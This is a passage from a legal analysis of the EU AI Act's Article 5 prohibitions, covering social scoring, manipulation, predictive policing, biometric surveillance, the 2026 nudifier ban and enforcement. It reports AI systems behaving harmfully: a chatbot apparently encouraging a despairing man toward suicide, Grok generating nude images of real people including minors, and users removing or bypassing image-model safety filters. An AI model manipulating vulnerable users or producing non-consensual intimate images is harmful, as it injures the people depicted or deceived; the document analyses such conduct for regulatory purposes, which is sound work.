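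The posts and work appraisals come from unrelated parts of the claimants' lives. The Commission says the ban covers an almost identical system, in which a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour and performance at work. Both the office and the company that sold the software have therefore broken the law, and nobody has to prove that a claimant suffered significant harm.

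If the software used only income, rent and household size, the ban would probably not apply. The Commission accepts that authorities may use relevant, lawfully collected data to check whether benefits go to the right people. The system would still be high-risk and need human oversight once that duty applies. The office could still break the law by overreacting, for instance if it stopped all support and demanded two years' benefits back because a claimant had failed to declare a €30 gift.

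Water bills would be a harder case. A utility company collects the data to charge for water, which has nothing to do with welfare, but very low use may show that nobody lives at the claimant's address. Under the wording of Article 5, the test is whether the social contexts are unrelated, which suggests a ban. The Commission also asks whether the data has an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, which makes the practice easier to defend, especially if a national law permits it. The Commission's reading keeps useful checks lawful, but it also lets an authority justify using data from almost any source by showing that it helps to detect fraud.

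European governments have run similar systems. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI in February 2020 because the legislation behind it did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum describes another Dutch system, which the tax administration used to record suspected fraud. The national data protection authority found it unlawful because it had no legal basis and its purpose was not sufficiently defined.

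Neither decision relied on the AI Act, so claimants had some protection before the ban. That protection does not always work quickly. Liberties reported in January 2025 that the French family benefits agency was still using an algorithm that a campaign group had found discriminatory after reviewing its source code.

### Are the bans too hard to prove?

Liberties complained that nearly every part of the manipulation ban "rests on adjectives" and that the Act doesn't say how to measure a "material" distortion or a "significant" harm. The Commission's guidelines now list factors to consider, but they don't set an amount of money or length of time that would settle a case. The Future of Privacy Forum still finds the threshold high and some of the conditions "highly subjective". Both criticisms are fair, because the ban sets a general standard that must be applied case by case.

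Krook applies the ban to the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blamed the chatbot, which had promised him they would live together in heaven. Krook thinks the ban could apply in principle but doubts anyone could prove a violation. The man was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone, and even harder to prove that it manipulated him "purposefully".

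The Commission's guidelines largely resolve the difficulty over purpose, because they cover manipulation that a system learned by itself. They also help with causation, because an authority can act when harm is only likely. The authority could test whether the chatbot encourages users in distress to harm themselves, without establishing why one man died. The ban is therefore more useful for stopping a dangerous product than for assigning blame after a death.

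*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that chatbots can also mislead people with statements that are all true. It argues that the ban misses such cases by covering only intentional, subliminal manipulation. This overstates the gap, since the Act also covers deceptive techniques and unintended effects, and the Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading under EU consumer law. But the practical worry is justified, because if a chatbot gives someone slightly one-sided financial advice for a year, it will be very hard to show which answer led to a bad investment.

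The main reply to these critics is that the law must leave room for ordinary persuasion. Advertisers try to change people's decisions, many by appealing to emotion. The Commission also wants to protect some manipulative or deceptive practices, such as fake phishing emails that teach employees to recognise scams and a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. These practices remain lawful mainly because they are unlikely to cause significant harm, so a ban without the significant-harm condition would need a long list of exceptions.

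Lesser harms can also fall under other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm, so the companion app might break it even if each user lost only €10. This protection is weaker outside commerce. For example, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, automated profiling for political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

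The harm threshold therefore seems justified, but proof is still difficult, and the guidelines address that difficulty differently for social scoring and manipulation. When an authority checks a scoring system, the Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that their data is relevant and that any worse treatment is justified. It places no similar burden on companies suspected of manipulation, although they often hold the best evidence. The maker of the companion app, for example, can compare what users spend with and without the plea, while an outside authority would first have to obtain the data.

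## When are facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing banned?

The bans in Article 5(1)(d) to (h) mostly concern policing and biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or walk. Unlike the bans on manipulation and exploitation, they do not require proof of significant harm. An authority only has to show what a system does, where and for whom. The scope of the bans therefore depends heavily on a few limiting words. Crime prediction is banned only if it relies "solely" on profiling or personality, scraping only if it is "untargeted", and police facial recognition only if it happens in "real time".

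### Predicting who will commit a crime

Ban (d) rests on the idea that the law should judge people by what they do, not by what software predicts they will do. Recital 42 of the Act lists traits it might use, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the ban covers a police system that picks out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It probably also covers a tool that rates children as future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

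The ban on predictive policing does not apply when an AI system supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons on the dark web, an AI system may combine local crime patterns with records of the suspects' number plates. A judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial may consult a risk tool trained on criminal histories, age groups, income and employment. The Act classes such tools as high-risk.

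Many systems fall between these examples because they mix personal traits with police data. The European Commission wants any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force cannot escape the ban by adding a token fact. For example, a force might score young men by age and address, then add how often officers have stopped each of them. The stops are verifiable, but they may only show where officers patrol, so they should not be enough to escape the ban. A burglary conviction would probably take the system out of the ban, because it is a fact about the person's own conduct.

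The ban on predictive policing does not cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, unless the software then rates residents as more likely to offend because they live in a bad neighbourhood. It also does not cover predictions about companies or about administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A shop or bank may profile customers to protect its own business. But if the police ask a software company to predict who will commit human trafficking, the ban can apply to the company as well.

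### Scraping faces

Ban (e) covers tools that build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The European Commission's main example is a company that gathers faces from social media, converts each one into a string of numbers and lets customers upload a photograph to find a match. This closely resembles Clearview AI's business. Posting a picture publicly does not mean that someone has agreed to be in the database.

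Searching the web for one fugitive, or for a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore outside the ban. A company cannot avoid the ban by collecting everyone's facial images one group at a time, because the Commission looks at the end result.

The ban on untargeted scraping for facial recognition does not cover voice samples, scraping without AI, or face collections used only to train image generators. It applies to building a database but not to searching one. Article 5 does not stop a company that quit scraping before February 2025 from keeping its old database, but data protection law decides whether anyone may use it. The Commission already considers untargeted scraping for facial recognition unlawful under data protection law, so the ban forbids little that was legal before. It does add higher fines and extend to the supplier of the scraping tool.

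### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Ban (f) covers AI that infers people's emotions or intentions at work or in education. Although its wording does not mention biometric data, the European Commission reads it as limited to such data. Under this reading, the ban covers software that detects anger in an employee's typing rhythm, but not software that detects it in the text of their emails.

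A system may detect that a newsreader is smiling but may not infer that the newsreader is happy. Pain and tiredness count as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that warns a drowsy lorry driver is allowed.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, volunteers and people who work from home. It focuses on whose emotions the system is meant to read. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for impatience, but not its employees'. A supermarket may use cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, if it makes sure the system does not track staff. Schools may use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, but not to measure students' anxiety.

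The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress in someone who handles hazardous chemicals if a lapse of attention would be dangerous, but may not use the results to judge performance. An autistic employee may use a system that helps to interpret colleagues' expressions. Using software to check a whole workforce for burnout or depression remains unlawful, even if the employer wants to help.

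### Does emotion recognition work?

Emotion recognition usually assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 papers to examine that assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), which the European Commission cites in its guidelines. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Angry people often do not scowl, and people who scowl may be concentrating or have a headache. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations. Recital 44 of the Act makes the same three criticisms, citing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

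Later research has not settled the matter. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that recorded both what people felt and what their faces did. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time, and a full or partial one about 23%. Cowen and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable result in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations worldwide, such as weddings or sports events. These shared patterns across many videos do not show that software can tell what one employee feels during one meeting.

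Even a fairly accurate emotion recognition system can be useless when the emotion is rare. In a school with 1,000 students, five might be furious enough to become violent. Software that detects 80% of furious students and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag four furious students and about 50 calm ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of calm students, there are about five false alarms for every four correct ones, which teachers might find useful.

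The ban would remain in force even if the technology improved that much, because Article 5 contains no accuracy threshold. Recital 44 also gives a second reason for the ban, which is that employees and students have little power to refuse such an intrusive technology. Better accuracy would make this problem worse, because the software would reveal more of what people keep private, such as anger an employee hides from a manager. The case for forbidding general monitoring would therefore remain, but the case for forbidding screening for depression would be weaker, particularly if employees could choose to take part and only a doctor saw the results.

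The ban protects a shop's employees but not its customers. The imbalance of power between employer and employee also explains this better than the weak science does, because faces are equally unreliable evidence of emotion in both groups.

### Sorting people by sensitive traits

Ban (g) forbids using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, a social media platform may not infer users' politics from their photographs to target advertisements. The European Commission also applies the ban to a system that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice or religion from a face, so a supplier cannot avoid the ban by admitting that its product does not work.

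The list leaves out age, sex, disability, health and skin colour. The Commission distinguishes skin colour from race, though sorting people by skin colour could have much the same effect as sorting them by race. Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, so the ban covers a system that infers religion from facial features but not a camera that flags every woman in a headscarf, even though a headscarf is much better evidence of religion. Data protection law restricts the collection of information that reveals religious belief, but it allows more exceptions than Article 5.

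The ban has two exceptions. First, a shop's virtual try-on tool may analyse a customer's face because the tool is a minor part of another service and cannot work without the analysis. Second, anyone may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric data, for example to check that a training set represents every ethnic group. Under the same exception, police may sort seized abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify the victims. Critics worry about how far police will take this exception. In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) identifies the labelling and categorising of biometric data as a sensitive point in Italy's draft decree on police AI.

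### Live facial recognition by police

Ban (h) applies only when police, or someone acting for them, use live remote biometric identification in a publicly accessible place.

Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station identify people remotely, but a ticket gate that passengers approach to scan their faces does not, and neither does an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport. The ban also covers recognition by voice or gait. Publicly accessible places include shops, stadiums and stations, whoever owns them, but not prisons, border crossing points or websites.

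The Act does not specify how long a delay must be before identification stops being "real-time". The European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Screening everyone who enters a concert is real-time identification, but running the recording through the same software after a fight is not. The ban may also cover police who secretly photograph someone with a phone and immediately search a database for a match.

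Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder or rape, if the maximum penalty in that country is at least four years in prison.

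Police may use live identification for these three purposes only if a national law allows it. A member state may permit all three, some or none. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the EU adopted its restrictions on police biometrics and crime prediction under its data protection powers. Denmark has an opt-out in this area, so the restrictions do not bind it, and they bind Ireland only in part.

Suppose a child has been kidnapped and police have reason to think the kidnapper will drive through a particular city. Under Article 5(2) to (7), they would have to take these steps:

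1. Assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency, registration can follow later.
2. Ask a court, or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, to approve this particular search. The approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought to what is strictly necessary.
3. If there is no time to wait, start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
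4. Use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and take no decision with adverse legal effect on anyone based solely on a match.
5. Notify the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that checks AI systems, and the data protection authority.

Italy filled in this framework with decree 160 of 2026, which took effect on 30 September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes the version that the cabinet approved in August, which allowed only two of the three purposes. Police could look for victims and missing people or respond to serious threats, but could not search live for a murder suspect who posed no such threat. They would have to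 compare faces with a database built for each search and delete it when the approval expired.

The dispute in Italy was about who gives the approval. Il Post reported that a public prosecutor would, which is controversial because prosecutors represent one side in a criminal case. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a double check by a prosecutor and a judge. The deputy justice minister said that control would be divided between them but did not explain how. Whether the law complies with Article 5 could depend on who gives the approval. In *Prokuratuur*, a 2021 case about phone records, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise police access to the data, and the same reasoning could easily apply to facial recognition.

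### Searching recorded footage

The Act treats identification from recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a suspect or a convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for approval, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to make the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence, such as footage of someone breaking a window.

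The rules for searching recordings are lighter than those for live identification. Any specific criminal offence is enough, however minor, and no special national law is needed. The deadline in urgent cases is twice as long. Police still may not carry out untargeted searches of recordings with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

The EU postponed Article 26(10), along with other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027. Until then, national law and the EU's separate directive on police data set the limits. The directive allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but it does not require a court to approve each search.

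### One camera network, four uses

Using software to compare faces from a railway station's cameras with a list can be lawful or unlawful, depending on who uses it, when and why.

| Use | Does ban (h) apply? | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Police look for a wanted murder suspect as people walk past | Yes, but an exception is available | A national law that allows live searches for suspects, and approval for this search |
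| Police look for a known fare dodger as people walk past | Yes, with no exception | Nothing can make it lawful where fare dodging is a crime |
| Police identify a protester from yesterday's footage | No, because the search is not live | A link to a specific offence or threat, and in some cases approval, from December 2027 |
| A shop in the station checks customers against a list of known thieves | No, because the shop acts for itself | A legal basis under data protection law, and compliance with high-risk duties from December 2027 |

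Using facial recognition to find a fare dodger would be harder to classify in a country where travelling without a ticket is only an administrative offence. The Act defines law enforcement in terms of crimes and threats to public security, so the search might fall outside the ban and under general data protection law. A government could not avoid the ban simply by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence. The European Commission notes, in discussing crime prediction, that the Court of Justice decides for itself what counts as a criminal offence.

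Police may search for a person who threw a bottle at a protest. Once Article 26(10) applies, it will forbid them from identifying everyone who attended, because that would be an untargeted search.

Ban (h) does not stop a shop from using live facial recognition to look for a shoplifter, even though the Commission uses a shoplifter as its example of someone the police may not look for this way. The ban does apply if the police instruct and supervise the shop, because the shop is then acting on their behalf. The usual defence of treating shops differently is that only the state can arrest and imprison people, and that data protection law already restricts how shops use facial data. But a shop may still throw out a customer in front of their neighbours because the software wrongly identified them as a thief.

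### Do the exceptions hollow out the bans?

Padella argues that the exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls in Italy's draft decree risk making the European guarantees meaningless. Governments consider the same exceptions a fair balance. When the Italian plans caused alarm in July 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that using AI to follow people's daily movements in public was clearly forbidden, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect the AI Act.

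It is easy to see why the exceptions exist. A kidnapped child may be in a crowd for only a few minutes, and even a large team of officers could not compare every face with a photograph in that time. Outside the EU, the British government makes a broader version of this argument. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and promises an independent watchdog. The police would have caught some number of these people anyway, and the total doesn't show how many. It supports allowing some use of the technology, but it is little evidence of whether searches need to be live.

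The criticism of "solely" is largely justified. Police have plenty of records of past crimes, and a system that makes substantial use of them is usually lawful, so the ban stops the crudest forms of profiling and leaves most predictive policing to the high-risk rules. A total ban would also have removed tools that judges and parole officers use to decide whom to release, and they would still have had to make those predictions without software. But that argument better supports an exception for courts and parole decisions than a general one for police deciding whom to watch.

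The word "untargeted" has worked better. The Commission's rule against collecting faces group by group closes the obvious loophole, and few companies could build a useful database of the general public by searching for named individuals. The ban's weakness is old databases, and the word "untargeted" did not cause that problem.

Critics of the ban's "real-time" limit have a strong point about protest. Recital 32 of the Act gives the effect on freedom of assembly as a reason for the ban, but searches of recordings can also deter protesters, as the EDPB and EDPS warned. Another reason in the recital applies mainly to live searches, because officers act on a match immediately and have little chance to check it. That justifies stricter rules for live use, but not a delay in the rules for recordings.

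Italy's decree allows facial recognition software on existing cameras, but police may switch it on only after a crime, to identify people already under suspicion. According to Il Post, the most disputed clause concerned places and events with special public order needs. Padella describes it as allowing databases of the faces of everyone at a public event. The cabinet amended the clause before approving the decree, and il Giornale reported that the new safeguards included deleting images after seven days and keeping no permanent biometric archives. Seven days is still long enough to identify someone who attended a march, so the protection depends on whether officers use the software only after a crime and only to identify suspects.

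The national security exclusion in Article 2(3) exempts systems from the whole Act, not just from one ban. It covers even systems that private companies operate, if they are used "exclusively" for national security. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the legislators had limited room to do otherwise.

The word "exclusively" is meant to prevent abuse. If an intelligence service lends its facial recognition system to the police for an ordinary murder inquiry, the Act applies to that use. Governments also cannot call just any crime a matter of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), another case about phone data, the Court of Justice reserved the term for threats to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, and distinguished such threats from crime, even serious crime.

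Conversely, Recital 24 of the Act allows a security service to use the station's cameras to follow people live for national security purposes without the approval, registration and notification that Article 5 requires of the police. Some countries may require a warrant under other laws. Under the AI Act, no outside authority learns of the search, so nobody can challenge the government's claim that it concerned national security.

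## How does the 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images work?

The two newest prohibitions, (ba) and (bb), apply to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. France, Italy and several other countries have laws against sexual deepfakes themselves. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that such laws often fail because offenders are hard to identify, victims carry most of the burden of reporting, and the tools stay online. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough".

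### From the Grok scandal to the ban

For years, small websites had offered "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude picture of the same person. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew the most public attention to the problem, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). In early 2026, Grok's users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). X blocked the feature after an international outcry.

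Regulators had to rely on older laws. In January 2026, Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened another in February under data protection law. These laws govern how X handles risks, illegal content and personal data, but none directly bans software that digitally undresses people.

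The Commission's bill of November 2025 to amend the AI Act proposed no new prohibitions. Members of the European Parliament first pushed for one, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the bill through Parliament. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026), the member states added their own version on 13 March, when Parliament already had a similar one. Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text in May, and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

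Under Article 112(1), the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing and report its findings to Parliament and the member states. It can add a high-risk use to Annex III itself, unless Parliament or the member states object, but a new prohibition requires an amending law. The EU mentions this review duty in Recital 10 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, although the pressure for the new bans came from the Grok scandal and from members of Parliament. The ban applied within a year of the scandal, partly because a bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation, which may not be the case when the next harmful practice appears. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

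### Which images count

Ban (ba) applies only to realistic depictions of an identifiable person who has not consented. The person's face, voice or body must be realistic, but the scene need not be, so a convincing nude of a politician on the moon counts. A fake sexual audio recording also counts. Consent must be explicit and cover the particular material, so posing for one nude photograph does not allow anyone to generate another.

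The image must show sexually explicit activity or intimate parts, which the European Union lists in Recital 12 as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore doesn't cover a realistic image that strips someone down to a bikini, which is a large gap because many of the Grok images did just that. But a company can program a filter to follow an anatomical list much more easily than a word such as "degrading".

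Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing picture. The better reading is that this does not exempt software that puts a stranger's face on a pornographic actor's body, because the software generates new material of a second person, who has not consented. A literal reading might exempt it, since the swap exposes nothing new, but that would allow one of the oldest kinds of deepfake.

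Doctors may use AI systems that generate nude depictions of a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency, if medical and data protection law allow it.

Ban (bb) has no exception for consent. It also covers images of children who do not exist, because it does not require an identifiable person. The exceptions for criminal investigators and safety testers depend on whether national law gives them a defence. A company may therefore be able to test its safeguards against child abuse material in one member state but not in another.

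### Who breaks the law

Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the law by supplying a system in either of two situations:

- generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

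The first condition is meant for nudifiers, but their operators can claim that they only intend to generate nude images of people who have consented. The EU anticipates this argument in Recital 12, which states that anyone who offers a system intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

Most nudifier sites seem to fall well short of that. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten sites by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, a researcher on *Targeted and Ignored*. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings, which record only what the uploader claims. To avoid harming anyone, the testers uploaded a photorealistic image of a woman or man who did not exist. No site rejected the image because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a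 nude result for free.

The image did not show a real person, so the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. But a site that properly verified consent should have refused the image, because someone who does not exist cannot consent. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photos or legal protection to test them with real images that people have donated.

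Deployers have a narrower duty and break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the forbidden material, whether or not the system has safeguards. For example, an advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator to make shoe adverts does not violate the ban if the software accidentally produces a nude.

### An open-weight model without its filter

A small company publishes an open-weight image model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The accompanying software blocks sexual prompts and blurs nude results. A user deletes this filter and makes nude images of a colleague.

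Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from Article 5. The company did not build its system for nude images, so its liability depends on the second condition. If the user only had to delete one line of code, the change was hardly a "significant technical modification", and the company should have foreseen it. An authority could reasonably decide that a filter anyone can switch off is inadequate. The company would be in a much stronger position if it had removed nude images from the training data, so that the user had to retrain the model on thousands of new pictures.

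The company must also correct misuse it learns about, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Under the EU's Recital 12, corrective measures need only be reasonable for the way the provider released the system. The company could fix the next version and warn the websites that host the old one. Because it can do so little after release, it has more reason to build protection into the model.

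It is less clear whether the user breaks the ban. Private users do not count as deployers, so the AI Act may not cover someone who makes the images at home. However, an authority could argue that abusing a colleague is not purely private. Criminal law is the more obvious remedy, and the EU confirms in Recital 15 that the new bans do not prevent prosecution.

Liability is clearer if the user publishes the unfiltered version. Köver explains that when someone deliberately removes the safeguards, the result counts as a new system, and that person is liable for it. The original company can still be liable if its own release lacked adequate safeguards. The clearest case is a website that installs the unfiltered version and sells nude images, since its purpose is to generate them.

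Such websites use open-weight models. At least two that Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The label does not show whether someone had modified the model or how well Alibaba had protected it.

Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover the misuse of open-weight models. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, warned during the negotiations that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text is a sensible compromise because it takes into account how easily someone could misuse the model. But a small developer may struggle to predict how much modification an authority will consider "significant".

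### Are "reasonable and adequate" safeguards too vague?

The ban prohibits all systems built to undress people, but it prohibits general-purpose systems only if their providers haven't protected them well enough against making intimate images. Banning only purpose-built systems would have been clearer for companies, but it would have left out Grok and let providers of nudifiers avoid the ban by renaming them photo editors. Banning every system capable of making such images would have outlawed many ordinary image generators.

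The Grok case illustrates how the standard might work, although the ban does not apply to events before December 2026. Once thousands of users had produced nude images with Grok, the outcome was clearly foreseeable and reproducible. An authority would still have had to decide whether X's safeguards were adequate.

Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", but Recital 12 offers some guidance. It suggests measures for each stage, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

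Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital it may be enough to make it less likely. Only the article is binding, but no filter is perfect. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people, yet Köver notes that users can get around these blocks too. If a filter stops 99.9% of a million attempts, a thousand images still get through, and neither the article nor the recital settles whether that is acceptable.

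The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on the day the bans took effect. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, anyone may comment until 8 January 2027, so providers must comply before they know the final interpretation. The guidelines would be most useful if they described a standard test, with a set of common tricks for bypassing filters and a failure rate above which safeguards are inadequate. That rate would need regular revision as filters and tricks improve, but guidelines are much easier to revise than Article 5.

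The vagueness mainly affects companies that have taken some precautions and cannot tell whether they have done enough. It matters less for the worst systems, because even without guidelines a company can tell that it may not advertise an app for making nude images of classmates.

### Deepfakes of members of the European Parliament

Many of the worst sites are also the hardest to reach. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues used customised Google searches to look for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They did not download any images. They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

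| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page showing the member's portrait or biography beside a link to an AI generation tool | 22 |
| An active page about the member, raw material or a request for images | 11 |
| A search result whose content was no longer findable | 37 |
| A search result from a website that authorities had removed | 26 |

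Some members appear in more than one row. The figure of one in six includes results for which an image may never have existed, because some websites use politicians' names just to attract visitors. The firmest finding is that manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were still online. Those eight are about 3% of the women in the Parliament. The true number may be higher, since the search could not find images in private chats or on pages that Google does not list.

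The audit took place before the ban applied, so it cannot show whether the ban works, though repeating it in a year or two could help. It does show what the ban leaves out. A website that only hosts finished images does not supply an AI system, and a gateway page that only links to a nudifier probably does not either. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the rules to gateway pages.

They also found that the websites were small and often registered or hosted outside the EU. An authority will find it hard to fine an anonymous operator with no office or bank account there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still online when the ban began, and that the only one apparently gone was governed by Estonian law. One website is very little evidence, but its disappearance is what we would expect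 if the ban mainly affects operators that European authorities can easily reach.

Offshore sites still rely on other companies to reach customers and stay online. Mantzarlis found that nudifiers depended on mainstream firms such as Google and Cloudflare, which provides websites with security and hosting. On 2 December, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. Shultz and colleagues would go further and legally require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

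They also want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities seize it. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but Google searches for ten members of the Parliament still returned results from it almost four months later.

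## Are the bans enforced?

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5. Several websites describe such fines, including three supposed decisions of 14 February 2026, but these seem fictitious. The best-documented cases are a round of inspections in Denmark, an Italian warning about a stress-detection tool and a dispute over facial recognition in Hungary.

### Who enforces Article 5?

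Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid system in which member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems and the European Commission enforces those on general-purpose models. Each country's market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

A country can also divide supervision of the bans among several authorities, as Denmark has done. According to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, a guide by the Danish Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and biometric sorting, and the court administration handles part of the work. This puts specialists in charge of sensitive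 data, but some products will concern more than one authority, such as a tool that scrapes faces from the web and then sorts them by ethnicity.

The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, whose developer also trained the general-purpose model behind them. National authorities are usually responsible for apps built on another company's model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission could enforce the rules on prohibited practices only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first bans began to apply.

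Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out how a national authority can remove a product from the market:

1. The authority evaluates the system, and the company must cooperate.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not obey, the authority bans or restricts the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states.
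4. They have 30 days to object in cases under Article 5, instead of the usual three months. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the system too. If somebody does, the Commission decides within 60 days.

One active authority can therefore get a product removed from the whole EU market. It can do much less about an employer or police force in another country that misuses a lawful product, because only the authority in that country can inspect them.

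### How high are the fines?

Larger companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two. The examples below are invented.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |
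| Mid-sized software company | €200 million | €14 million | €35 million |
| Start-up | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |

Under the rule for small companies, one mistake need not bankrupt a start-up, but the rule also protects some of the worst offenders. A two-person company that sells a nudifier app and takes in €1 million a year risks a fine of at most €70,000, which is less than a month's sales and would hurt the company far less than an order to shut the app down.

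Public bodies may face no fine, because each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. That matters for the bans on social scoring, crime prediction and live facial recognition, which welfare offices and police forces are often the most likely to break. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million.

### How many countries have working authorities?

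Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 countries in March 2026.

That figure is only a rough guide to who can enforce the bans. A country may have an authority that is missing from the list, or an authority that lacks the powers it needs. Italy named its national AI authorities in a law of September 2025, but the decree setting out their powers was still a draft in late July 2026, when the Italian data protection authority gave its opinion on it (Garante Privacy, 2026).

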